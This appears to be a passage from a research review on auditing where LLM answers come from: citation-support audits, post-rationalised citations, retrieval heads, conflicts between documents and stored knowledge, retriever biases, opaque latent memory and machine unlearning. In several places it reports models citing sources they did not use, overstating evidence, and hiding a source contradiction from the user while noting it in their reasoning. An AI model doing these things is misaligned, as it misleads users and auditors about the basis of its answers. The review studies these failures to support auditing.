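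Westlaw's tool cited *Robers v. United States* for the opposite of what the Supreme Court decided. Lexis+ AI cited *People v. Lopez* to support a vehicle-search rule that the court had overturned in that case. Both citations lead to real cases on the right subject, so checking only that the links work would miss the errors.

The tools listed the documents they had retrieved but didn't show which passages the model received, so Magesh and colleagues often couldn't tell whether a mistake came from the search or from the model's reading. They also found that Westlaw's tool sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without citing anything. They suspect that the software adds citations after the model has written the answer, leaving out any case that Westlaw's database marks as bad law. If so, the software omits citations for the claims that most need checking.

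More recent audits mostly cover assistants that search the web, and they use another language model to judge whether the source supports the answer. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 models write research reports and checked whether each cited link opened, whether the page was on topic, and whether it supported the specific facts. For the eleven commercial models, at least 94 per cent of links worked and more than 80 per cent of pages were on topic. The pages supported the facts much less often, from 39 per cent of the time for GPT-5 Mini to 77 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5.

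Support also fell as the agents searched more. With a limit of two tool calls, 79 per cent of GPT-5.4's cited claims passed the fact check, but only 17 per cent passed with a limit of 150. Claude Opus 4.6's pass rate fell from 80 to 58 per cent. Onweller and colleagues think the models mix up facts when they have more sources to combine.

Their method probably makes the citations look somewhat worse than they are. Their software applies a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it, including sentences the model may not have meant to source. The judge also fails any claim it is unsure about. Other measures give quite different results. *DeepTRACE* (2025) puts citation accuracy for research assistants at 40 to 80 per cent. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites another framework's scores of 78 per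 cent for OpenAI Deep Research and 94 per cent for Claude with search.

Part of the disagreement may come from the treatment of partial support. *OpenBioRQ* (2026), a test on unsolved biomedical questions, covers 4,649 citations that three open-weight models made to real papers. The cited paper fully supported the claim in 37 per cent of cases and partly supported it in 47 per cent. The support rate is therefore 37 or 84 per cent, depending on whether partial support counts. In the remaining 16 per cent the model had cited the wrong paper, and these errors had no detectable connection with whether the rest of the answer was well grounded. An auditor therefore can't use the general quality of an answer to decide which citations to check.

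Citations also leave out sources. Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, analysed conversations donated by 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek, along with the search results behind each answer. They also put 1,000 of the users' prompts directly to the same companies' models. They split the answers into individual claims and looked for support in the citation next to each claim, then in the answer's other citations, and finally in search results the answer didn't cite.

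The citation next to a claim supported it in 30 to 46 per cent of cases, depending on the product and setting. With ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, between 14 and 53 per cent of claims had support only in uncited search results. More than 15 to 20 per cent had no support in anything the search returned, and these claims were the least accurate. An auditor with the full search results could find many of the uncited sources, but one with only the finished answer might conclude that the model had made up the claims those sources support.

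A claim can have a supporting source and still overstate the evidence. Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026), in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, call this smoothing. For each main conclusion in a report, one agent gathers supporting evidence from all the cited documents, and another looks for evidence that limits or contradicts it. A judge model then scores the conclusion from 1 (fair) to 5. Across seven systems and four benchmarks, between 23 and 93 per cent of conclusions scored 3 or higher, which the researchers regard as materially misleading. Gemini Deep Research did worst, and OpenAI's Luna 5.6 and Sol 5.6 did best. The true rates may be lower, because a human annotator gave a 3 or higher to only 62 per cent of the claims the judge had flagged.

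In the same study, Luna opened only 19 per cent of the documents it cited on one benchmark, and Claude Sonnet 5 opened 2 per cent. Luna worked almost entirely from search snippets, with a median length of 585 characters. An auditor who finds a supporting sentence on the linked page therefore can't assume that it was ever in the model's context window. To check, the auditor needs a retrieval log that includes the snippet itself.

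### Whether the source produced the claim

Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, set out what a citation would need in order to show where an answer came from. Let A be the set of documents that the system retrieved, s a statement in the answer, and aⱼ the document it cites. The citation is faithful if

- aⱼ is in A,
- aⱼ supports s, and
- aⱼ had a causal effect on s.

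The audits described so far test the second condition. The third is harder to test, because a citation looks the same whether or not the model used the source. In the researchers' example, a system answers that the capital of Germany is Berlin and cites a document that states this. The model may have taken the answer from the document, or it may have produced the answer from its training and then found a matching document, which the researchers call post-rationalisation. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) also describes citations that are correct but "not causally responsible" for the answer, and looks for the mechanism inside the model.

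The output alone can't show whether the cited source produced the answer, so Wallat and colleagues propose two checks that any faithful citation should pass. Changing the relevant information in the cited document should change the statement or make the model rely on other evidence. Adding irrelevant text elsewhere should not change the citation.

The researchers tried the check with irrelevant text on Command R+, Cohere's 104-billion-parameter model trained for use with retrieval. The model answered questions from Natural Questions, a collection of real search queries, using five retrieved passages. The researchers took a short cited phrase from each answer, such as "Emperor penguin", added it to a document that the model hadn't cited for that phrase, and asked the question again. When the phrase reappeared in the new answer, the model cited the altered document 12 per cent of the time if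 the document was random, 57 per cent if the model had marked it as relevant but hadn't cited it, and 55 per cent if the model had cited it for something else.

The experiment by Wallat and colleagues doesn't fully support their headline figure that up to 57 per cent of citations are post-rationalised. They didn't measure how often the model would have cited the same documents without the added phrase. Command R+ can also attach several sources to one phrase, so it could cite the altered document and keep the original citation.

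### The test with a control

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the experiment with the missing control and allowed only one citation per sentence. Their base model was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model that its developer had trained to follow instructions. Each trial had three steps:

1. The model answers a question from five passages and ends every sentence with one citation.
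2. The software takes the four consecutive words of a sentence that contain the most characters, and adds them to the end of a passage which that sentence didn't cite. The cited passage stays in the prompt unchanged.
3. The model answers again. The software finds the sentence that best matches the original one and checks whether it now cites the altered passage.

The effect of the planted words is the difference between two rates:

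effect = P(cites the passage | words planted) − P(cites the passage | no words planted)

In the main version, the researchers altered a passage that the search returned but the sentence didn't cite. The control rate is zero by design, because taking the four planted words out restores the original prompt exactly. The software always picks the model's most likely next token, so the model repeats its original answer and citation. In another version, the researchers also swapped the passage for one from an unrelated question. Without planted words, the models cited that passage in 17 of 7,625 cases.

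The control made the biggest difference for passages that the answer already cited in another sentence. The researchers selected these passages because the answer cited them, so the citation rate without planting was 100 per cent. After planting, the base model's answers cited them somewhere in 79 to 90 per cent of cases. Without the control, that rate would look like widespread post-rationalisation. Planting had an effect of 11 to 20 percentage points when only citations in the matching sentence were counted.

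Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents, Search-R1, ReSearch and R-Search, which other researchers had trained from the same base model by reinforcement learning. This training rewards a model when an automatic check finds its final answer correct. All four models received the same prompt and passages for each question. The table gives the percentage of sentences whose citation moved to the altered passage in the main version.

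| Dataset | Passages from | Base model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Wikipedia | 14.0 | 12.8 | 14.1 | 14.7 |
| QAMPARI | Wikipedia | 9.1 | 13.4 | 7.5 | 12.2 |
| HAGRID | Wikipedia | 14.8 | 13.8 | 13.6 | 18.6 |
| RAGTruth | Web pages | 2.9 | 4.1 | 3.6 | 5.9 |

Khan and Bhuyan summarize that roughly one in seven of the base model's citations is unfaithful on Wikipedia-based questions. That fits Natural Questions and HAGRID, but the rate across all three Wikipedia datasets is about one in eight. The rate on RAGTruth is much lower, so none of these figures should be quoted as a fixed property of the model. RAGTruth has both longer answers and different source material, and the experiment can't separate their effects.

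Reinforcement learning brought no detectable improvement. Search-R1 and ReSearch scored slightly above the base model on some datasets and slightly below it on others, and none of these differences was statistically significant. R-Search scored below the base model on all four datasets, but only the 3.0-point drop on RAGTruth was significant (95 per cent confidence interval 1.2 to 4.8). The experiment had an 80 per cent chance of detecting a change of about 7 points, so a large improvement is unlikely, but the experiment could easily have missed a small one.

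This result is expected, since the reward doesn't depend on whether the agent cites the right passage. Still, these agents normally run their own searches over several rounds, whereas here they had to answer from five passages chosen for them. The study also had no model trained on the same data without reinforcement learning, so it can't isolate reinforcement learning's effect.

In one trial, the base model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited a passage about Ledger. The software then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited that summary, although the passage about Ledger was still in the prompt.

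This is good evidence that the model sometimes chooses citations by matching words, but weaker evidence about how many ordinary citations are unfaithful. The model may have used the passage about Ledger the first time, even though four planted words later moved the citation. A citation that doesn't move may still be post-rationalised, if the model could answer without the passages and cited the right one because it was the closest match. Khan and Bhuyan point out that the planted words are in the altered passage, so a model that cites it could be following the instruction to use the passages. They didn't check any cases by hand to see how often this explained the citation.

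### A correct citation and a wrong conclusion

Most of the planted citations are bad, and a careful reader could catch those. A correct citation can mislead an auditor more seriously if the model didn't use the source to produce its answer. In the earlier question about business tenants' right to renew, the model answers from its weights and cites a solicitor's letter that gives the same rule. The manager opens the letter, finds the sentence and wrongly files the letter as the source of the advice.

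Later the law changes, and the company deletes the letter. An auditor will see from the file that the letter was the only source for the old advice, and will conclude that the problem is fixed. But deleting the letter didn't change the model's weights, so the next manager who asks may get the same outdated answer, with no citation or with a citation to another old document that agrees. Every document the auditor checked was genuine, and the citation was correct when the model wrote it.

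The auditor could have caught this by asking the question again without the letter, or with the letter altered to state the opposite rule. If the answer stays the same in both cases, the letter didn't determine it. A changed answer is harder to interpret, because it shows that the model uses the letter when it contradicts the model's existing knowledge, but not that the model needed the letter when the two agreed.

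### Citing from full documents and from retrieved passages

Few experiments compare the two designs on citation quality, and their results point in different directions because they measure different things. The most direct comparison is an old one. Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *L-CiteEval*, gave eleven models contexts of up to 48,000 tokens, divided into numbered chunks, and asked for a chunk number after every statement. They measured citation recall (whether the cited chunks fully support the statements) and citation precision (whether the model avoids citing irrelevant chunks), and combined them as

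F₁ = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Even GPT-4o scored only 33 out of 100 on questions about a single document when it had the full context. Retrieval notably improved the citations of open-weight models but made their answers slightly worse. The citations probably improved because a model given fewer chunks has fewer wrong ones to choose from. Tang and colleagues describe the gain as better faithfulness, but they measured whether the cited chunks supported the answers, not whether the models relied on them. The models are also two years old, and the longest contexts in the test were a small fraction of the property company's archive.

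Models overstated fewer conclusions when they had full documents in the prompt. Singha Roy and colleagues gave Luna and Sonnet 5 the full text of the documents each had cited after a web search, then had each model write its report again with search turned off. They also tried adding instructions to match the strength of each claim to the evidence. The table gives the percentage of conclusions that scored 3 or higher for smoothing.

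| Material and instructions | Luna 5.6 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 29 | 61 |
| Web search, with instructions | 26 | 44 |
| Full cited documents | 23 | 51 |
| Full cited documents, with instructions | 12 | 25 |

The instructions helped most when the model had the full text, because a model can't mention a limitation that appears only in a part of the document it hasn't read. A search had already chosen the documents, so the result doesn't compare an archive-sized prompt with a search. It is better evidence for combining the two designs, with retrieval selecting whole documents and the model reading each one in full.

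Retrieval also limits how complete a set of citations can be. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues, 2026) used questions that each depended on two to four facts from different news articles. The top ten passages contained at least one of the facts for 82 per cent of questions, but all of them for only 19 per cent. For the other 81 per cent, the model couldn't have cited everything it needed. Its citations might still all have been correct, just as the lease correctly supports the wrong end date for the Hull warehouse.

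A long prompt that contains every document doesn't have this limit, but the model may still fail to cite what is there. Banerjee and colleagues hid two relevant facts in contexts of up to a million characters and asked models for their line numbers. GPT-5 cited each fact more than 95 per cent of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 cited the main fact 65 per cent of the time and the supporting one only 21 per cent. In the team's main comparison of the two designs, models answered better with full papers than with passages retrieved from the same papers, but the team did not compare citations there.

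Their prompts require the model to give the line numbers of its evidence before it writes the answer. This order gives the citation a chance to influence the answer, although a model could still determine its answer internally first and then select lines that fit it. On difficult contexts of 300,000 to 900,000 characters, asking for citations this way raised the accuracy of the Claude Sonnet and Gemini models by 9 to 19 percentage points. GPT-OSS-120B, one of the open-weight models, didn't benefit.

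Nobody appears to have used the planting test to compare full-document prompts with retrieved passages, so it is not known whether post-rationalisation is more common in one design than in the other.

### When support is enough

If an auditor wants to know whether an answer is true, or whether the company could defend it to a client, a supporting citation is enough however the model arrived at the answer, provided that somebody reads the source. Lawyers often remember a rule first and then look up a case to cite for it, but the judge who reads the brief only wants to know whether the case establishes the rule.

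Wallat and colleagues are less comfortable with this in law and medicine, where documents can be so complex that it is hard to judge whether they support an answer. A reader who can't fully check the source is partly trusting that the model worked from it. If the model instead answered from memory and chose a source that looked right, the reader trusts the citation more than they should.

A source that supports an answer is only part of the evidence on whether the answer is true, as the Hull lease shows. Someone also has to look for documents that contradict the answer, as the second agent in the smoothing study did.

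The reply doesn't work when the audit concerns the system's behaviour and not just the answer. A developer fixing a mistake needs to know which document caused it, and a company that deletes a client's letter needs to know whether the system's answers will change. An investigator may need to know whether a confidential file improperly influenced a decision. The model could have relied on that file but cited a public document that happens to agree. The citation would still pass every check for support. To detect the file's influence, the investigator has to run the model again without the file.

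## Inside the model and the retriever: how information is selected

Removal experiments and citation checks work from outside the model, but researchers who have its weights can also look inside for the parts that carry a fact from a document to the answer. If these parts were few and stable, an auditor could watch them while the model writes and see which document it is using, without the extra runs that removal experiments require. So far, these parts look less stable than researchers first thought.

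### Attention heads and how researchers test them

Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model often used in this research, processes text in 32 layers. The model keeps a vector for every token, and each layer adds to that vector in two ways. Attention heads, 32 in each layer and 1,024 in all, bring in information from earlier tokens. A feed-forward block, or MLP, then processes each token separately, and much research locates stored facts in these blocks.

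For the current token, a head computes a query vector q and compares it with the key kᵢ of every token so far. The comparison gives each token a weight:

aᵢ = exp(q·kᵢ / √m) / Σⱼ exp(q·kⱼ / √m)

where m is the length of the vectors. The head then adds up the tokens' values in these proportions, Σ aᵢvᵢ, and passes the result on. These are the same keys and values that the KV cache stores.

A large attention weight on the Hull letter shows where a head took information from, but the rest of the model may not use that information. To find out whether the head matters, researchers set its output to zero and run the model again. For comparison, they usually do the same to an equal number of randomly chosen heads, because damage anywhere might make a model worse. Activation patching is more precise. The researcher runs the model on two prompts that differ in one respect, saves internal values from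 the first run and inserts them at the same place in the second. If the second run's output moves towards that of the first, the values at that place carry information about the difference between the prompts.

### Heads that copy from long inputs

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, hid a sentence in a long unrelated text and asked the model about it. In one example, the sentence recommends eating a sandwich in Dolores Park in San Francisco. They counted a head as copying a token if the head gave its largest weight to a token in the hidden sentence and the model then wrote that same token. If k is the set of tokens in the hidden sentence and g the set of tokens a head copied, then

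retrieval score = |g ∩ k| / |k|

In about 600 tests per model, with texts of up to 50,000 tokens, only 3 to 6 per cent of attention heads had an average score above 0.1. The researchers called these retrieval heads. Switching off the top 50 brought every model's score on the retrieval test below 50 per cent, while switching off 50 random heads did much less damage. Without its retrieval heads, a model still wrote fluent sentences but answered incorrectly, recommending the beach instead of what the text said.

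Two further results suggest that the heads could be useful for auditing. Switching them off hardly affected the model's answers to questions it could answer from its weights. And when a model with its heads intact made something up, those heads were mostly attending to the first token of the input. An auditor might therefore treat inactive retrieval heads as a sign that an answer didn't come from the documents. Active heads are less informative, since the models sometimes copied from the wrong place.

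Later work confirms that such heads matter, but which heads are identified in a model depends on the detection method. Bayram (2026), in *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?*, hid random five-character passphrases in texts of up to 4,096 tokens. Switching off 87 retrieval heads in OLMo-2-7B cut recall from 100 per cent to zero, and switching off 58 in Qwen2.5-7B cut it to 58 per cent. Switching off random heads made no difference in either model. Two reasonable detection methods agreed on only 47 per cent of the retrieval heads in OLMo and 22 per cent in Qwen.

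An incomplete list of retrieval heads can make them look irrelevant. In Qwen2.5-14B, Bayram disabled an eighth of the dimensions in each chosen head, picking the dimensions that matter most over long distances. Doing this to 30 per cent of the retrieval heads lowered recall by only 4.5 percentage points, but doing it to all of them lowered recall by 97.5 points.

The active heads also change while the model writes. *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that in Llama-3.1-8B, about 13 heads were copying at any one token, but 238 of the 1,024 did so at some point. When the researchers switched off the heads active at each step, others began copying in their place, but accuracy fell to zero by the time 20 were off. A monitor that tracked a fixed set of 20 heads would miss much of the copying.

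All these scores count only exact copying. *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025) points out that the scores can miss heads that help the model paraphrase or reason about a passage. In the Hull case, a copying score might register the model writing "2031" but not its inference that "the premises" means the warehouse, where a mistake is more likely.

### How one model produces a citation

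Retrieval heads help produce the answer, but the citation after it may come from a separate process. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, Ian van Dort and Maria Heuss looked for that process in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They ran each single-fact question twice, first with a short document that contained the answer and then with a similar sentence about something else. They instructed the model to cite the document only if it used it, and otherwise to answer from its own knowledge. For the question about Uganda's capital, the relevant document was "Kampala is the capital of Uganda."

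After writing "Kampala", the model can either open a square bracket for a citation or end the sentence with a full stop. The researchers took the difference between the model's raw scores for these two tokens, and measured each patch by how much of the preference for citing it restored:

score = (patched − irrelevant) / (relevant − irrelevant)

Suppose the difference is 4 with the relevant document, −2 with the irrelevant one, and 1 when the researchers patch values from the first run into the second. The patch then scores 3/6, or one half. The researchers also patched in the opposite direction to find parts that are necessary for the citation.

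Whether the model cites depends on many components rather than a single head. In the first layer, an MLP adds information to the word "Uganda" in the document, and this information reaches the same word in the question. Although the question is identical in both runs, patching the model's internal values at that word in the question was enough to restore or remove the citation. Many heads and MLPs in layers 10 to 20 then carry the signal forward. Corrupting one of these heads, number 8 in layer 15, removed more than 60 per cent of the citing behaviour, but restoring a single head typically recovered only 10 to 30 per cent. Near the end, an MLP in layer 16 and a head in layer 24 raise the score of the bracket relative to the full stop.

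To check that they had found the right parts, van Dort and Heuss increased and decreased the parts' output. Multiplying it by 1.2 restored over 90 per cent of missing citations, and multiplying the output of the necessary parts by 0.6 removed 9 of 13 unwanted ones. On 6,808 harder questions with several documents, amplifying the same parts raised the rate at which the model cited exactly the right set from 0.1 to 2.4 per cent. The parts therefore do affect citations on these questions, but amplifying them is very far from a working repair.

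It is less clear whether these parts track the passage that the model actually used. If they did, one would expect the model's internal state at the answer, "Kampala", to strongly influence the decision to cite, but it was not among the strongest influences. The researchers conclude that the model relies largely on matching names between the document and the question, which fits Khan and Bhuyan's finding that a few planted words can move a citation. However, the irrelevant documents were about other subjects, so a name match was enough to tell the two conditions apart. A document that mentions Uganda but not its capital would be a better test of whether the model checks anything more. The study also didn't trace how the model produced the answer, so it doesn't show how far answering and citing overlap. It tested only one model, with 8 billion parameters, mostly reading a single short document.

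### When the text contradicts the weights

It is easier to tell whether an answer came from the document or the model's weights when the two disagree. An early account, *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict* (2024), divided the attention heads responsible into "memory heads", which promote information learned in training, and "context heads", which promote information from the prompt. Removing heads of one kind shifted answers towards the other source.

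The division depends on the prompt. In *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, Li, Chen and Tong (2025) ranked heads in the small model Gemma-2b by their effect when a prompt only stated a false capital city. Two of the top four had the opposite effect when a coherent paragraph supported the false claim. Switching off one of these two raised the probability of the prompt's answer by 13 percentage points with the bare statement and lowered it by 17 with the paragraph. An auditor therefore can't label a head once and then use its activity to tell where later answers come from.

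*Slow to See, Slow to Suppress* (Paraselli, Hua and Pavlick, 2026) explains how a document can override a stored fact. Normally, MLPs in the early and middle layers add stored facts about a person or building to the tokens of the name. If the prompt contains a contradicting statement, attention from the name to that statement suppresses these MLPs, and the stored fact has less influence on the answer. When the researchers blocked this attention, the models shifted towards their stored answers. When they also reset the MLPs to their suppressed state, most of the shift disappeared, so the attention must work largely through the MLPs.

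The suppression often fails if the prompt shows a photograph instead of a name, because the model takes more layers to identify the subject. When asked which country a building was in, Gemma-3-12B kept to its stored answer 2 per cent of the time if the prompt named the building and 83 per cent if it showed a picture. Models also differ a lot with text alone. Ministral-3-8B kept to its stored answer on the same question 89 per cent of the time.

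For larger models, researchers can only measure how often the answer follows the document. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) asked five models factual questions, such as who directed a film, and supplied a sentence with a false answer. The table gives the percentage of answers that followed the sentence in three situations: with no special instructions, after the model had given its own answer earlier in the conversation, and with an instruction to rely on its own knowledge.

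| Model | Sentence alone | After its own answer | Told to use own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99 | 85 | 8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 98 | 84 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 98 | 96 | 12 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96 | 53 | 71 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 85 | 73 | 51 |

The models adopted the false answer less often when the fact was well known. After giving its own answer, GPT-5.5 switched to the false one for 95 per cent of obscure subjects but 71 per cent of popular ones. The rates in the first column are high partly because the models answered only 40 to 62 per cent of the questions correctly without any document.

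Wording matters in smaller models too. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, tested 31 open models and found that larger ones generally relied more on their weights. But in Qwen3-14B, rephrasing the question alone changed the share of answers that came from its weights by up to 95 percentage points, so no single rate can describe how readily a model follows a document.

These results determine whether correcting a document changes a system's behaviour. In both designs, the corrected text reaches the model through the context window and must override whatever the weights hold. The weights probably hold nothing about the Hull lease, so little conflicts with a corrected end date, provided that the search finds it or the long prompt no longer contains the old version. In *FutureBench*, Lai and Huang (2026) tested a similar situation, using news events that took place after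 six models were trained. Given a passage with the right answer, the models answered correctly 72 to 87 per cent of the time.

The question about renewal rights is harder because the model may have learned the old law. A passage reporting a change in the law contradicts what the model learned, as a false passage does, so how often models adopt false passages is a rough guide to how often they would accept a correction. When Lai and Huang told GPT-5.1 to settle conflicts by choosing the answer it believed, it adopted false answers about events from before its training ended 43 per cent of the time. The rate rose to 75 per cent when they told it to check the passage's reliability and either answer from it or decline. The second instruction also made it decline more often when the passage was true, and its accuracy on true passages fell from 92 to 63 per cent. An operator who adds a request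 to check sources should therefore test whether the model still accepts genuine corrections. The test should start in a new session, because a model that has already given the old answer may repeat it.

A model's answer often won't mention that a document contradicts what the model would otherwise have said. *Choosing a Side is not Enough* (Luo, Rath and colleagues, 2026) gave five recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5, documents that contradicted facts the models had repeatedly got right. In the multiple-choice test, only about a third of the responses pointed out the contradiction. The most common failure was to adopt the document's claim without comment. Gemini and the two open-weight models noted the conflict more often in their reasoning than in the explanation they gave the user, so auditors should keep the reasoning when they can.

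### From small open models to a million tokens

On an open model, these methods can show that certain heads are necessary for copying or citing, but they can't yet trace an individual answer to a particular document. *When Seeing Overrides Knowing* (2025) comes close to doing this for images. It shows that the heads that determine whether the model follows a picture or its stored knowledge also indicate which part of the picture contradicts that knowledge. A text version would be useful to an auditor, who would still have to check its results against removal experiments.

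The largest model in the retrieval-head experiments described here has about 47 billion parameters, and most have between 7 and 14 billion. Wu and colleagues searched for the heads in texts of up to 50,000 tokens, one-sixteenth of the property company's archive. It is not known whether the same heads retrieve information in a prompt of a million tokens, or how many heads a monitor would have to follow. Architecture may also matter, since *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval* (2026) found that models of the same size retrieve better from long inputs if they have fewer, wider heads. As with AT2, only the provider could run these experiments on closed models such as GPT-5.5 and Claude.

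### What the search ranks high and what it misses

Retrieval adds a selection step before the model reads anything, and the embedding model that makes the selection is also a neural network. Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025), in *Collapse of Dense Retrievers*, tested several such models, including Dragon+ and Contriever, with pairs of documents that differed in one feature. For each feature they used 250 questions, scored both documents against each question, and calculated

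t = mean of [M(Q, D₁) − M(Q, D₂)] / standard error

where M is the similarity score. A large positive t means that the model consistently scores the first kind of document higher.

A document scored higher if the sentence with the answer came at the start. A single sentence about an episode of *The Simpsons* scored higher than the same sentence followed by a plot summary. Repeating the subject's name also raised a document's score, as did spelling it the way the question did. For example, a page about the architect "Seyhun" scored higher than the same page with the spelling "Seyhoun". These features often affected the score more than whether the document contained the answer.

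The researchers then combined several features in a document that lacked the answer and paired it with one that contained the answer. In one pair, the first document repeated the name of a video game without naming its publisher, while the second named the publisher in the middle of unrelated sentences. Even the best embedding models ranked the document with the answer higher less than 10 per cent of the time. When the language model was given the documents they ranked higher, it did 34 per cent worse than with no documents. These pairs were artificial and deliberately extreme. The t values measure how consistent a preference is, so they don't show how often a real passage drops out of the top five.

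The letter about "the premises" has several of these disadvantages, since it never names the warehouse, and the new end date may come several paragraphs down. Adding BM25 wouldn't help, because it also gives higher scores to text with matching words.

An auditor can investigate this kind of omission quite cheaply. Cut into 500-token passages, the archive has about 1,600 of them, and rerunning the search without a cutoff gives the rank and score of every one. If the letter comes 240th, the auditor can replace "the premises" with "the Hull warehouse", or move the date to the top, and score it again. This is the paired test of Fayyaz and colleagues applied to a single document. With access to the embedding model's weights, the auditor can go further and split the score into contributions from pairs of words. If the vectors for the question and the passage are sums of one part per token, then

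q·d = Σᵢ Σⱼ qᵢ·dⱼ

and each term shows how much one word in the question and one in the passage added. The researchers used this method to show that "esteban gomez" in a question failed to match "estevao gomes" in a document.

The rerun must use the same embedding model, the same passages and the search text that the software actually sent, which may differ from the manager's question. The rerun shows why the search missed a known letter. Finding a missed letter that the auditor doesn't already know about takes a wider search, and nobody appears to have measured how many omissions a wider search finds. Still, the search gives every passage a separate score that an auditor can reproduce. A model reading the full archive produces no such ranking, because its selection is spread over many attention heads and changes from token to token.

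### Memories stored as numbers

The external stores discussed so far contain text, which is much of their appeal to an auditor. Some newer systems instead store the model's internal numerical vectors. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025), a survey, calls this latent memory and describes three ways to form it: a separate model can generate the vectors, the system can reuse earlier computations such as a KV cache, or it can compress those computations. *Learning to Remember* (2026) adds that a KV cache is normally only working memory, but becomes long-term memory when the system saves it and reuses it in later sessions.

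*Trained Persistent Memory for Frozen Decoder-Only LLMs* (2026) describes one such system, which leaves the language model's weights unchanged and adds a memory bank P, a table of n vectors with d numbers each. A small trained adapter writes to the bank and reads from it inside the model's own computation. Unlike a prompt, the bank persists between sessions and doesn't have to be supplied again each time.

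Suppose the property company's assistant had such a bank, with 64 vectors of 4,096 numbers each. In the first session it reads the Hull lease, the adapter writes to the bank, and the original text then leaves the context window. In a later session a manager asks about the warehouse, the adapter reads from the bank, and the model answers 2027. If the assistant had kept ordinary notes, the manager could have found the line "Hull lease ends 2027" and corrected it. The bank instead holds 262,144 numbers that together compress everything written to it, so there may be no number that represents only the lease.

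A log of such a system can show that the model read the bank, but it can't show in words what the model got from it. A store of uncompressed KV entries is slightly easier to audit because the operator can label each entry with its source document and token, although the entry may also carry information from earlier text. An auditor can test whether either kind of memory mattered by emptying it, but this doesn't show whether the model had stored the wrong date or misread the right one. Asking the model what it remembers is unreliable, because it may fail to mention something that later affects an answer. The operator can save the original text and a record of each update alongside the memory, but nobody can check the memory against them by reading it, which is also true of OpenAI's encrypted compaction items.

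## Deletion experiments on external stores

If a company keeps its records as text, someone can find a record, delete it and confirm that it is gone. The assistant's answers may still not change, because in either design the model's weights may hold the same fact, and removing it from the weights is much harder.

### Removing a fact from the weights

The surest way to make a model forget a document is to train it again from scratch without that document, but this costs far too much to repeat for every request. Machine unlearning adjusts the existing weights instead. As Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, explain, most methods that work by further training look for weights θ that make a sum of three terms small. Slightly simplified, the sum is

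J(θ) = a·F(θ) + b·K(θ) + c·Ω(θ, θ₀)

F is small when the model no longer gives the unwanted answers. K is the model's ordinary error on material it should keep, and Ω grows as the weights move away from their original values θ₀. The developer chooses a, b and c.

The methods differ mostly in F. Gradient ascent runs training in reverse on the unwanted examples, which makes the model worse at them but can also damage its writing in general. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) pushes less hard on an example once the model is unlikely to give the old answer. RMU steers the model's internal values for the unwanted text towards a fixed random vector while holding those for other text in place.

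Weight editing replaces a fact instead of suppressing it. Methods such as ROME and MEMIT locate the weights behind one association, such as that between a building and its city, and change them so that the model gives a new answer for the same name. Traces of the old answer may remain, so Xu and colleagues count an edit as a removal only to the extent that someone has tested for those traces.

Knowledge deleted from a model's weights can often be recovered. Xu and colleagues reviewed research up to August 2026 and found that deletions that seemed successful could fail recovery tests. Testers have recovered "forgotten" material with adversarial prompts, with a little more training, and by sampling many answers to the same question. Even quantization, which operators routinely use to save memory by rounding the weights to fewer bits, can bring it back. Newer methods resist recovery somewhat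 better. PISCES, which edits only the directions in the weights that a separate tool has linked to a concept, held up better against retraining than the methods its developers compared it with.

The survey gives few recovery rates, and some apparent recoveries are false. One kind of attack searches for artificial input vectors that make the model produce a given string, and it can succeed even with strings the model never learned. The evidence shows that unlearned knowledge can return, but not how often.

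Unlearning also tends to damage what the model should keep. Lin, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Truly Forget?*, used a set of 4,000 questions about 200 invented authors. They tried to make two models with 8 billion parameters forget ten of the authors, and scored each answer by how many words it shared with the correct one:

F₁ = 2 × shared words / (words in the answer + words in the correct answer)

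They tested NPO and two variants of gradient ascent. Gradient difference adds ordinary training on the other authors, while KL minimisation keeps the model's token probabilities for those authors close to their original values. The table gives the average F₁ in per cent.

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B, forgotten authors | Llama-3.1-8B, other authors | Qwen3-8B, forgotten authors | Qwen3-8B, other authors |
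|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 49.8 | 50.2 | 43.6 | 43.4 |
| Gradient difference | 43.5 | 48.7 | 20.9 | 32.0 |
| NPO | 27.0 | 34.4 | 21.9 | 24.7 |
| KL minimisation | 47.9 | 50.4 | 16.8 | 19.1 |

On both models, the method that most lowered the score for the forgotten authors also did the most damage to the score for the other authors. It isn't clear what score would indicate complete forgetting, because even a wholly wrong answer shares some words with the right one, and the results include no model that never learned about the ten authors.

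### Models trained to look facts up

Another approach is to keep facts out of the weights from the start. *Pre-training Limited Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* (2025) introduced models that learn to query a database for facts. The developers marked up the training text so that each factual statement contains a lookup call followed by the returned value. Training excludes that value when measuring the model's error, so the model learns when to make a call and how to word it but is not trained to memorise the answer.

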